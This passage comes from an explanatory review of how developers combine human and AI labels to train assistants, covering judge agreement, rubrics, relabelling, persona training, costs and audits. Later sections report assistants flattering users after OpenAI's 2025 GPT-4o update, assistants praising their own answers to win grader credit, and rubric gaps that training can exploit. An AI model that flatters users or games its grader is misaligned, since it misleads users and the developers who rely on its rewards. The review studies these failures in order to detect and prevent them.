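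The same appears to hold for a known taboo. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hid a cultural mistake in the details of a larger request, such as a plan that involves throwing away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. GPT-5.2 judged whether the assistant had noticed the problem, and it matched human labels on 87.6% of 350 scenarios, with a kappa of 0.75.

Together with the other studies, these results suggest that judges apply a stated norm well but struggle when the standard is a community's own taste.

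| Study | What people and judges compared the answer with | Agreement between judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Arif and colleagues | a documented norm | kappa 0.72 to 0.73 |
| Vo and Koyejo | mostly a documented norm, with detailed criteria | correlation 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Choi and colleagues | a known taboo | kappa 0.75 |
| Ayad and colleagues | a definition of the behaviour and their own judgement | best weighted kappa 0.63 |
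| Ochieng and colleagues | a general rubric and their own judgement | correlation 0.26 to 0.89 |
| Lee and colleagues, *Jury Duty* | their own taste | best weighted kappa 0.27 |

Kappas and correlations aren't directly comparable, and the studies used different judges and tasks, so the order in this table is only suggestive. The Luo and Hausa stories are also clear exceptions. The judges had only a general rubric and no written account of what Luo readers like, yet they ranked the stories about as well as any judge in the table, so a written norm isn't always necessary.

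A more basic problem with the comparison is that, in the studies with a documented norm, people checked the answers against the same document as the judge. *The Culture Within* used three people for 75 countries, so they could hardly have drawn on their own experience for most situations. High agreement there means that a model can compare an answer with a written norm about as well as a person can. That is useful, but it is closer to reading comprehension than to knowing what an Indonesian host would think. Written norms also make people agree more with each other, which raises the level of agreement a judge can reach with them.

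Another part of the same study comes closest to a direct test. The three advice-writing models chose between two options, and they picked the documented behaviour 76 to 87% of the time when the prompt named only the country and 93 to 98% of the time when it also stated the norm. This supports the view that writing a norm down helps, at least with applying that norm. But the norm also determined which option counted as correct, so the result can't show that people in those countries would have been happier with the choices.

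To settle the question, researchers would need to run an experiment that none of these studies ran. People from one community would judge a set of answers by their own taste. One judge model would then label the same answers twice, once with a written account of that taste and once without.

Relying on written norms is also risky, because models tend to follow them even when they are wrong. Arif and colleagues gave the three models the opposite of the documented norm, for example that people in Thailand generally give direct criticism. The models picked the documented behaviour only 29 to 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Free-form advice that fitted the documented norm was 32 to 47 percentage points less common than when the prompt named only the country.

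The models still contained the correct information. When the researchers stopped Llama 3.1 8B from using the false statement while it answered, the share of fitting advice rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as with no stated norm. Training on examples with false norms also raised the share, to between 85% and 93% across the models.

If a judge behaves the same way, an outdated norm in a rubric could make the judge's labels consistently wrong. Checking the judge against people might not reveal this, because annotators who follow the same rubric would give the same wrong labels and the kappa would still be high. A developer needs some labels from community members who haven't seen the rubric.

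A norm may be accurate but describe the wrong group. GPT-5 and the annotators differed substantially on 78 of the 400 responses that Vo and Koyejo checked. The largest share of these cases, 38%, involved fine distinctions between subgroups, such as religious or regional communities within a country. Another 24% came from confusing a long explanation with a coherent one, which also happens when judges score depth. Adjusting for length raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81.

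### Judging in languages other than English

*XL-SafetyBench* provides the best of this evidence on languages, because native speakers helped select the scenarios and assistants answered in the local language. In a typical scenario, the assistant had to notice that a plan to write name tags in red ink in South Korea was a mistake. People from seven countries, including South Korea, Japan, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, labelled answers to check the judge. GPT-5.2's overall agreement suggests that a strong judge can work across several languages when it is told what to look for. However, with 50 scenarios per country, the margin of error for any one country is about nine percentage points, and the overall figure could hide poor agreement in one language.

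Judging style in another language may be harder. In Ying and colleagues' test of creative writing, the best reward model did worse in Chinese than in English, but the tests in the two languages used different texts and annotators, so language may not be the cause.

The Xichangana stories were the only ones in Portuguese, which people use for formal writing in Mozambique. The readers found the Portuguese fluent but Brazilian, and one pointed to its frequent gerunds. A judge trained mostly on Brazilian Portuguese might not flag this as odd. The judges may have overrated the stories for that reason, or perhaps because they had less information about this community's customs, such as not wearing a hat in a hospital. Since no other community's stories were in Portuguese, nobody can separate the two explanations.

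Translating a judge's instructions doesn't seem to change its judgments much. When Lee, Sharma and colleagues instructed the six models in simplified Chinese instead of English, the correlation with either pool changed by less than 0.06. A developer therefore can't rely on a Chinese prompt to make a judge apply Chinese standards. Language is also only a rough guide to culture. The Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories were all in English, but the judges did very well on some and badly on others.

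### Reporting agreement for each pool

Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's agreement with each reference pool separately. The project-plan example shows why. A judge that always picks the direct reply matches the larger group's labels 75% of the time and the smaller group's 20% of the time, for an overall agreement of 64%. Another judge might match the larger group 60% of the time and the smaller group 80% of the time. Its overall agreement is also 64%:

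0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 80% = 64%

A developer who saw only the overall figure would think the two judges were equally good, even though the first is nearly always wrong about what the smaller group wants. Averaging over groups with opposite preferences can also make a judge look mediocre for everyone when it is good for one group and bad for the other.

Reporting separate figures for each group requires enough labels from both. In a random sample of 500 labels, only about 100 would come from the smaller group, giving a margin of error of about eight percentage points around an agreement of 20%. That is precise enough to show the first judge's low agreement with this group, but not to compare two judges that differ by a few points. Collecting equal numbers of labels from both groups would make the comparison more even, and the developer could still weight the results by the number of users when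 it needs an overall figure.

Deciding what counts as a pool is harder. The five Indian raters in *DIWALI* came from five regions, and their average scores for one model ranged from 1.26 to 2.48. The spread could reflect regional differences, personal taste or different ways of using the scale, and with only one rater per region there is no way to tell which. A developer could ask several people from each region to rate the same answers. If people from the same region agree with each other much more than with people from elsewhere, it makes sense to report each region separately. If they don't, splitting the pool by region would mostly add noise.

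## Dividing the work between people and models

A developer who knows whose taste an assistant should follow still has to decide who does the labelling. Lee et al. and Banerjee et al. found no clear gain from pooling human and AI labels in one dataset, so it is probably better to give people and models different jobs. Developers can do this in five main ways, which can be combined.

### Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness

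Anthropic's Constitutional AI divides the labelling by objective. People pick the more helpful answer to ordinary requests, while a model picks which of two answers to a harmful request better follows a written principle. A single reward model learns from both sets of labels. Li and colleagues credit this work with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and note that it used no human labels to identify harmful outputs.

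Having models judge harm spares people from reading thousands of disturbing answers. It is also easier to write a principle against helping with a poisoning than one that describes a good condolence message. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports this division, since the assistant trained on AI labels gave harmless answers more often than the one trained on human labels.

Li and colleagues also used a model to find the harmful answers. They gave their assistant 14,000 harmful prompts, had GPT-4 pick out the harmful answers, and kept about 1,000 prompts that had produced them. The assistant then wrote a harmless version of each answer, and the researchers used the two versions as a training pair. In a test with 6,500 prompts about minority groups, a classifier marked 1.84% of answers as toxic before training. After 360 training steps, the figure was 0.76% with basic AI labels and 0.61% with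 the staged labels and the extra pairs, a difference of only about ten answers.

This arrangement is weakest on the tone of answers such as refusals and replies to people in distress, because harmlessness labels record only which answer is safer. Anthropic found that over-trained assistants could be harsh, or could add the same words of reassurance to most of their answers to harmful requests. Neither habit makes an answer harmful, so harmlessness labels do little to discourage it. Developers can address this by having people compare refusals for tone separately from safety.

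### People write the principles and a model applies them

Anthropic's character training, described in 2024, applies written principles to tone. Researchers write a list of traits, such as curiosity. Claude writes messages that relate to a trait, produces several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they show the trait. Researchers train a reward model on the rankings. People don't label the answers, but researchers check how each trait changes the assistant's behaviour. Anthropic's description doesn't compare the result with an assistant trained on human judgements of character, so it is weak evidence that the method works better than human labelling.

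Maiya and colleagues have since published an open version, Open Character Training. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning persistent traits from preference data and synthetic dialogues. A description of warmth doesn't identify for a model which sentence of a condolence message is cold, and an experiment by Shen, Xia and colleagues shows a limit of working from a description alone. They trained some models on a description of a persona and others on the same description plus a critique of each answer. A judge model preferred the models trained with critiques, which had a win rate of 59.6%.

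A rubric is more specific than a list of traits because its criteria can apply to a single request. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use this formula for the reward:

score(y) = Σ w_k · v_k(y) / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and v_k(y) is 1 if a model marks answer y as meeting the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults.

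Suppose the rubric for the condolence message gives 5 points if the message is ready to send, 3 if it mentions the father, and 3 if it assumes nothing about the family's religion. Answer A, the three-sentence message, gets 11 out of 11. Answer B gets 3 out of 11, or 0.27, because it offers five drafts and includes a line about a better place. But "Sorry to hear about your father. Regards" also gets full marks. If the developer adds 3 points for a specific offer of help, answer A still gets full marks because it offers to take Thursday's call, while the curt message drops to 11 out of 14, or 0.79.

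*RubricArmor* (2026) warns that rubrics written by models often have such gaps. In one of its examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names the right capital, so an answer that gets the capital right but another fact wrong earns the full reward. An assistant can learn to exploit these omissions during training.

#### Human-written and model-written rubrics

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels, and had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Judge models then picked the better answer using no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or the annotators' rubric.

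| Correct choices | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, so the low figures in the first column don't describe ordinary ones. In many of the pairs they kept, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. A human rubric that doesn't mention length or layout is especially useful on such pairs, so its advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

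Even so, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time with just two human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap.

The models mostly missed requirements that a request implies but doesn't state. Someone who wants to explain blockchain to their grandparents needs an answer without jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a correct calculation that used an invented rate. Tone is often implied too, since few people who ask for a condolence message add that it shouldn't sound like a form letter.

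Judges also misapplied good rubrics. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. A developer can prevent this by having the model mark each criterion and a program add up the points.

The evidence from training is mixed on whether a better rubric produces a better assistant. Rezaei and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on the same general prompts with different rewards. Judge models then compared the results on held-out prompts and on AlpacaEval.

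| Reward | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 39.0% | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| judge's score, no rubric | 51.3% | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| model-written rubrics | 52.8% | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| human-written rubrics | 62.2% | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| human-written, with criteria added during training | 68.2% | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics did clearly better than model-written ones before the adjustment for length, but neither produced any gain after it. The adjustment may have penalised some real depth, but longer answers could account for much of the advantage on the held-out prompts, for which the researchers reported no adjusted figure.

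*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found no advantage for human-written rubrics on medical questions. Assistants scored 34.8% after training on human-written rubrics and 35.9% after training on rubrics that a model wrote while looking at a reference answer, which is probably a tie. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. The reference answer seems to have supplied the expertise that the model lacked. A developer could try the same with tone by giving the model a few messages that bereaved people found comforting.

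Giving a model other kinds of examples may help less. *RubricRAG* (2026) gave a model existing rubrics for similar questions. The rubrics it then wrote were closer to human ones in wording, but a model judging their meaning rated them lower. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model infer criteria from preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only rubrics that lead to the same choice as the preference label. This could turn an unexplained human preference into a criterion that developers can read, but if labellers simply liked long answers, the model might infer a rule about thorough coverage instead.

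#### How rubrics go wrong for tone

Automatic methods for improving rubrics may remove the criteria that matter most for tone. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests each criterion on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. It drops the criterion if the weaker model's pass rate is more than ten percentage points higher, since that suggests the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The paper reports that its rubrics agree with expert ones 9% better than those from the best rival automatic method.

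That test makes sense if the stronger model is better at whatever the criterion measures. But if 60% of a new model's condolence messages sound personal, compared with 80% of an older model's, the difference is −20 points and the method drops the criterion, even though it reveals a real weakness in the newer model. Tkachenko and colleagues also advise against subjective criteria that a simple model can't grade reliably, which could exclude warmth altogether. Somebody should read the list of deleted criteria before training starts.

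An assistant can also learn to exploit the model that applies the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which assistants began praising their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader gave them credit for it. To counter this, they compare answers from the current assistant with those from an earlier version throughout training, and a model turns new differences into criteria. This produced the best results in the table above, though a model still determines which differences matter.

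A total score can hide which criteria produce it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) re-examined a Korean study in which three readers scored 24 essays by language models and six by students. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and 44.7% of that lead came from spelling conventions and suitable register. All 72 ratings of the models' essays gave full marks for spelling, and 70 gave full marks for register. With so few student essays, the size of the lead is uncertain, but breaking it down by criterion is useful. If every condolence message gets full marks for polite wording, the assistant can't learn anything from that criterion, and a developer should look at the others.

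Finally, a rubric can leave out somebody's point of view. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria while playing several roles, then combines the scores. For cultural fit, this might include concerns that a single author would miss, but the roles are a model's guesses about what people want. Combining their scores into one number also brings back the problem of averaging opposite tastes.

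### A model labels everything and people relabel the doubtful cases

In targeted relabelling, a judge model labels the whole dataset and people check only the labels that look unreliable. Xu and colleagues report that their version of this method did better than full human labelling.

Developers can look for several signs that a judge is unsure about a pair. The judge may split its probability almost evenly between the two answers or change its verdict when their order is swapped, or two judges may disagree. These signs don't reveal mistakes that a judge makes confidently. If a judge gives a bulleted list of drafts a probability of 0.95 in both orders, nobody will check the pair, even if most people would prefer the plain message.

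Wedgwood and colleagues' figures show how common such cases could be. Their judges each agreed with people on about 69% of pairs and with each other on about 82%. For two judges with those rates, the pairs divide as follows:

| Agreement with the human label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| both judges agree with it | 60% |
| only one judge agrees with it | 18% |
| neither judge agrees with it | 22% |

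If people relabel only the pairs on which the two judges disagree, they will check 18% of the data. They will miss the 22% on which both judges differ from the human label. These pairs make up about 70% of each judge's disagreements with people. Some of those human labels must be careless, so the judges aren't always wrong, but a preference shared by both judges would produce this kind of agreement.

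The remedy is for people to check some of the AI judge's confident labels too. Of 1,000 human labels, a developer might spend 800 on pairs the judge was unsure about and 200 on a random sample of the rest. If people reject the judge's choice in 40 of those 200, the disagreement rate among confident labels is about 20%, with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. The developer can then look at what those 40 pairs have in common. If the judge chose the more heavily formatted answer in 30 of them, people should probably relabel all the pairs with a large difference in formatting, however confident the judge was.

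### A model drafts the critique and people decide

A model can also point out faults and leave the final judgment to a person. *R2-Write* (2026) used a version of this to check its rubrics on 50 creative-writing tasks and 50 reports. Three judge models scored an answer to each task and gave their reasons. Three human experts then reviewed each judge's scores and reasoning, and agreed with them 90.3% of the time on average.

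*R2-Write* concludes that the judges' scores come close to human judgement. But the experts saw a score and an argument for it before forming their own view. It is much easier to accept a well-argued 7 than to arrive at 7 independently, and they might have accepted a 6 with equally good reasons. The 90% figure is also far above the agreement between readers in the study of short stories, although the tasks and questions were different.

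The experts may therefore have been swayed without noticing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, simply seeing a model's suggested label moved people's labels strongly towards it. A critique also gives an argument, so it could well have a stronger effect, but neither study tested this for tone.

A developer can measure how much a critique sways labellers by giving one group a critique that favours answer A and another group one that favours answer B. If 75% of the first group and 50% of the second choose A, the choice of critique shifts the result by 25 percentage points. A third group that sees no critique would show which critique has more influence.

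A labeller may be right to change their mind after reading a critique. They might have overlooked the line about a better place, for example, and then realise that it could upset a family that isn't religious. Labellers can check whether a critique is right about a factual error, but a critique of tone may only offer an opinion, and a labeller with no strong view may adopt it.

It is safer to ask people for their own choice first, then show them a model's critique of each answer and let them change their choice. The developer should keep both the first and final choices. If the changes nearly always follow the model's preference, the final labels are largely AI labels, even though the developer paid people for them.

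### Separate feedback for different groups of users

All of these arrangements can still average out real differences in taste. In the project-plan example, a single reward model scored direct answers higher for everyone, including the group that mostly disliked them. A developer who keeps the two groups' feedback separate can train the assistant to answer in either style.

Shen and colleagues tried this with groups based on style instead of nationality. They read what participants in PRISM had written about how an AI should behave, and found recurring preferences for a warm or impersonal voice and for concise or thorough answers. The training data included 254 people in the warm group, 326 in the impersonal group, 127 in the concise group and 75 in the thorough group. The researchers used these to write a short description of each persona.

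The training then worked as follows.

1. Each persona gets an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a shared model writes.
2. The adapter answers a request, and a critic model reads the answer with the persona's description. The critic explains what to change and what to keep.
3. If the critic asks for changes, a copy of the original model reads the description and the critique, and supplies a target for each next word. The adapter learns to match these targets without seeing either text. If the answer needs no changes, the adapter doesn't train on it.
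4. A separate classifier, the router, learns to tell from a request which persona the user wants. It can combine a voice with a level of detail.

In this arrangement, people supply the preferences and a model supplies all the feedback on individual answers. A judge model compared the trained adapters with a model that had the persona's description in its prompt and used the same router, and the adapters had a win rate of 61.7%. Three people also judged 96 of these comparisons. By majority vote, the adapters won 43, lost 31 and tied 22, for a win rate of 56.3% with a margin of error of about nine points. The human check is therefore consistent with a small advantage or none.

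The warm and impersonal adapters gained the critic's approval early in training, while the concise one improved slowly and the thorough one ended with the lowest approval. Shen and colleagues suggest that changing voice may need only different wording, while changing depth requires deciding which information matters. When personas were combined, the warm and concise mixture beat the concise adapter in 72% of comparisons, but the warm and thorough mixture beat the thorough adapter in only 47%.

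Another model had added clues about the preference, such as "Keep it friendly and short, please!", to the test requests. The router identified the right personas in 85% of cases. Many users give no such clue, and the experiment didn't test whether PRISM's participants liked the answers written for their group.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to those participants in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original study, 530 of them talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One version was trained on each person's own earlier ratings and another on everybody's pooled ratings. People preferred these two versions to the original model and to a version with a description of the user in its prompt, but the individual version did only slightly better than the pooled one.

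This is a reason to doubt that separate feedback is worth the trouble. However, PRISM contains only about 45 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn an individual's taste. Groups of 75 to 326 people provide much more data. But pooled training can pick up some differences between users, because people with different tastes often ask about different things. Neither study compares group feedback with pooled feedback on real users, so a developer should make that comparison before maintaining several versions of an assistant.

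Training on either kind of feedback also made the assistant more sycophantic, more eager to form a relationship with the user, and wordier. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests but may suffer from them later. Group feedback could worsen the problem if a developer accepts every group's wishes without question. A group that likes warmth may also reward flattery, so the persona's description should say that the assistant must still point out errors.

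Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and found that it was a poor substitute. It ranked the four versions much as people did overall, but it predicted individual choices badly and raised different subjects. Asking users what they want may be a simpler approach, since participants preferred assistants that do this to assistants that infer it from demographics or past chats.

### What the arrangements cost

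Li and colleagues' prices from 2024 give a rough idea of the savings. Human labels cost them 6.3 yuan per pair, with three people judging each pair. AI labels from GPT-3.5 cost 0.35 yuan per prompt with the staged method. If one prompt counts as one pair, the costs for 10,000 pairs are:

| Arrangement | Cost in yuan |
|---|---|
| people label everything | 63,000 |
| a model labels everything | 3,500 |
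| a model labels everything and people relabel a tenth | 9,800 |

This overstates the cost of AI labels, because each prompt had nine answers, which make 36 pairs. AI labels cost about 0.01 yuan per pair, so 10,000 of them would cost roughly 100 yuan, and the mixed arrangement would cost about 6,400. The human price is also uncertain. Li and colleagues put the human cost of a nine-answer prompt at about 150 yuan, but 36 pairs at 6.3 yuan each come to 227. At 150 yuan per prompt, or about 4.2 yuan per pair, having people label all 10,000 pairs would cost about 42,000 yuan.

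On any of these assumptions, human labels account for most of the mixed arrangement's cost, so the main question is which pairs people should label. A developer could spend 12,600 of the 53,200 yuan saved in the table on labels for 500 extra pairs from each of four communities. This would bring the total to 22,400 yuan, little more than a third of the cost of full human labelling, and provide enough labels to test the judge on each community separately.

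Hiring experts costs more. Tkachenko and colleagues note that datasets with expert rubrics can require hundreds of doctors or bankers. A rubric for condolence messages should be cheaper, and a developer can reuse it for many requests, but people from the intended audience still have to write and test it.

### The argument over subtle qualities

Consistency is an argument for AI feedback, but only if the judge applies the right standard. A judge model can apply the same instructions to 10,000 condolence messages, while people get tired, and one person's scores for similar prompts often differ widely. But a model can also be consistently wrong, as Qwen 3 8B was when it gave repeatable but position-biased verdicts.

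Coverage is a better argument for using models. A model can label conversations about grief or depression that a developer wouldn't want to show to thousands of contractors, and it can work in languages for which labellers are hard to find. But few people are available to notice its mistakes in these cases. Ochieng and colleagues' results for AmaXhosa stories show that a model judge can do badly for one community and well for another, so broad coverage is useful only with a small sample of human labels from each community.

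The strongest argument is that explicit criteria make many subtle qualities easier to judge. A model may fail to identify what makes a message comforting, but it can detect unsolicited advice, and in Kumar and colleagues' study it did so about as well as experts. Judges also apply a written cultural norm more reliably than they predict a community's taste. But someone has to know which criteria to write, and the models in *RubricBench* were bad at this.

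As critics of AI feedback point out, a model has no experience of bereavement and can only predict how a bereaved person would react. But hired labellers often have to guess too, and in Kumar and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed with experts about dismissed emotions even less than the model did. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to use feedback from the people who will receive such messages than from human labellers in general.

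A more serious objection is that a single judge model's preferences can affect every answer an assistant gives. A pool of people has shared preferences too, but its labels also record disagreement, if the developer keeps it. If a judge model always picks the majority's favourite, its labels don't record that some people found that answer cold.

It makes sense to use AI labels most freely for format, where criteria are easy to state and people can quickly check the result. Cultural fit needs the most human work, because few people may know the standard and outsiders can't easily see the model's errors. Tone and depth fall in between.

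| Quality | Arrangement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | People from the intended audience write criteria and compare a sample of answers. A model labels the rest, with separate feedback for groups that want different tones. | Have people judge a random sample of the model's confident labels, and the tone of refusals, before they see its verdict. |
| Depth | People who know the subject write a rubric for each type of request. A model marks each criterion, and people relabel doubtful pairs. | Pad an answer without adding any explanation, and see whether its score rises. |
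| Format | A model labels everything, using rules about when lists and headings help. | Show people and the model the same content in plain prose and in markdown, and compare their choices. |
| Cultural fit | Community members describe their norms and label a sample of answers. A model labels the rest only where it ranks answers as they do. | Report agreement for each community, using labels from members who haven't seen the written norms. |

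## Checking what the feedback did to the assistant

Training can reinforce habits that nobody meant to reward, however a developer divides the labelling between humans and AI. OpenAI has published accounts of two such failures, one in how ChatGPT treated users and one in its choice of metaphors.

### Users liked the update and testers had doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

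OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. If they count for half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60.

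There is good evidence that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, people rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

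Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test. The results suggested they liked it, and the company's automatic tests generally looked good too. Some expert testers, who had spent much longer talking to the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test either. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

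The two groups of people disagreed, but the testers' judgement was more independent of the training. The thumbs signal rewarded the model for pleasing users in the moment, and the A/B test measured much the same thing, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on the test whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it was the only one of the three pieces of evidence that pointed to the problem. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

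The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they have felt uneasy about one that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from this case how reliable their warnings are. The case still shows that a developer needs some way to investigate a warning before release.

### Testing a reward before training on it

A developer can look for this problem before training starts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on a fixed reward will make an assistant agree more often with false beliefs. Under light training, agreement rises if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user. As training gets stronger, the highest scores matter more than the average.

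Suppose a user misreads a situation and says that a colleague's silence proves she is angry. The starting assistant corrects the user in 80% of its answers and agrees in the other 20%. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is so charming that it scores 4. Agreeing therefore scores only 0.4 on average, so the reward seems to favour honesty.

Xiao and Zhu's formula for the end point of training, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), gives these shares for different strengths of the penalty β:

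| β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| before training | 20% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% |

The strong penalty makes the assistant slightly more honest, and the weaker ones make it much less honest. A developer who compared only the average scores would have expected an improvement at every setting.

To check what the feedback did, developers can write prompts that contain a false belief, sample many answers from the starting assistant, sort them into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it, and compare the two groups' top and average reward scores. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between the groups were common and predicted which way behaviour shifted. The effect is small if the starting assistant almost never agrees with the false belief, because training then has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

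Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. It requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is easier for beliefs about the shape of the Earth than for beliefs about a colleague's mood. Lamparth and colleagues' work on length penalties is also a reason to check whether a correction has made something else worse.

### How a playful style filled ChatGPT with goblins

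The second failure took months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI noticed only because it was investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for those words to be included.

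Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered in the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so they were about 78 times as common per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained either word with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. An automated reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scores came from a judge model, a reward model or something else, or how large the differences were. Even a small difference can be enough to affect the model's answers if training applies it many times.

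The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but the habit also appeared without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop.

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. Training makes such answers more probable, so the assistant mentions goblins more often in the new answers it writes.
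4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next model imitates the examples, goblins included, and then writes more answers of the same kind.

By the fourth step, the habit persists without the reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did with its Nerdy personality off. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction was to avoid mentioning such creatures unless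 they were clearly relevant.

Comparing answers in pairs would probably not have caught this, just as it misses formulaic empathy. Only the repetition is a fault. A single goblin can make an explanation livelier, so a judge may reasonably prefer the answer that has one.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A trait audit looks for such changes directly by comparing many answers from two versions of a model. Findeis and colleagues did this for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025 while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. They couldn't use the experimental version, but the Chatbot Arena team had published its answers, so they gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets.

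Here, their strength measure is the share of pairs in which the Arena version shows more of a trait, minus the share in which the public version does.

| The Arena version | Strength |
|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| is more enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| engages the user more actively | 0.95 |
| uses more personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| keeps more strictly to the requested format | −0.14 |
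| uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| is more concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.95 means that the Arena version was the more enthusiastic one in at least 95% of pairs. The figure doesn't measure how much more enthusiastic it was, so one extra exclamation mark could count as much as ten. The audit also doesn't explain why the versions differed. Still, the results clearly describe a model whose writing style is geared towards approval, and the small negative figure for format suggests that it followed users' instructions a little less closely.

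### When a warmer manner costs accuracy

An assistant that becomes warmer but less accurate or candid is less helpful overall. In Chatbot Arena's data, Findeis and colleagues found that visitors favoured confident statements (strength 0.10) and slightly disfavoured answers that acknowledge uncertainty or limitations (−0.05). Training on these preferences, or on those of the annotators Hosking and colleagues studied, could make an assistant less likely to admit doubt.

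Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the most thorough test of warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's answers in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. GPT-4o was instructed to use caring language and reassurance, as if to a trusted friend, without changing any facts; the instructions are printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then trained five models to imitate the warmer answers.

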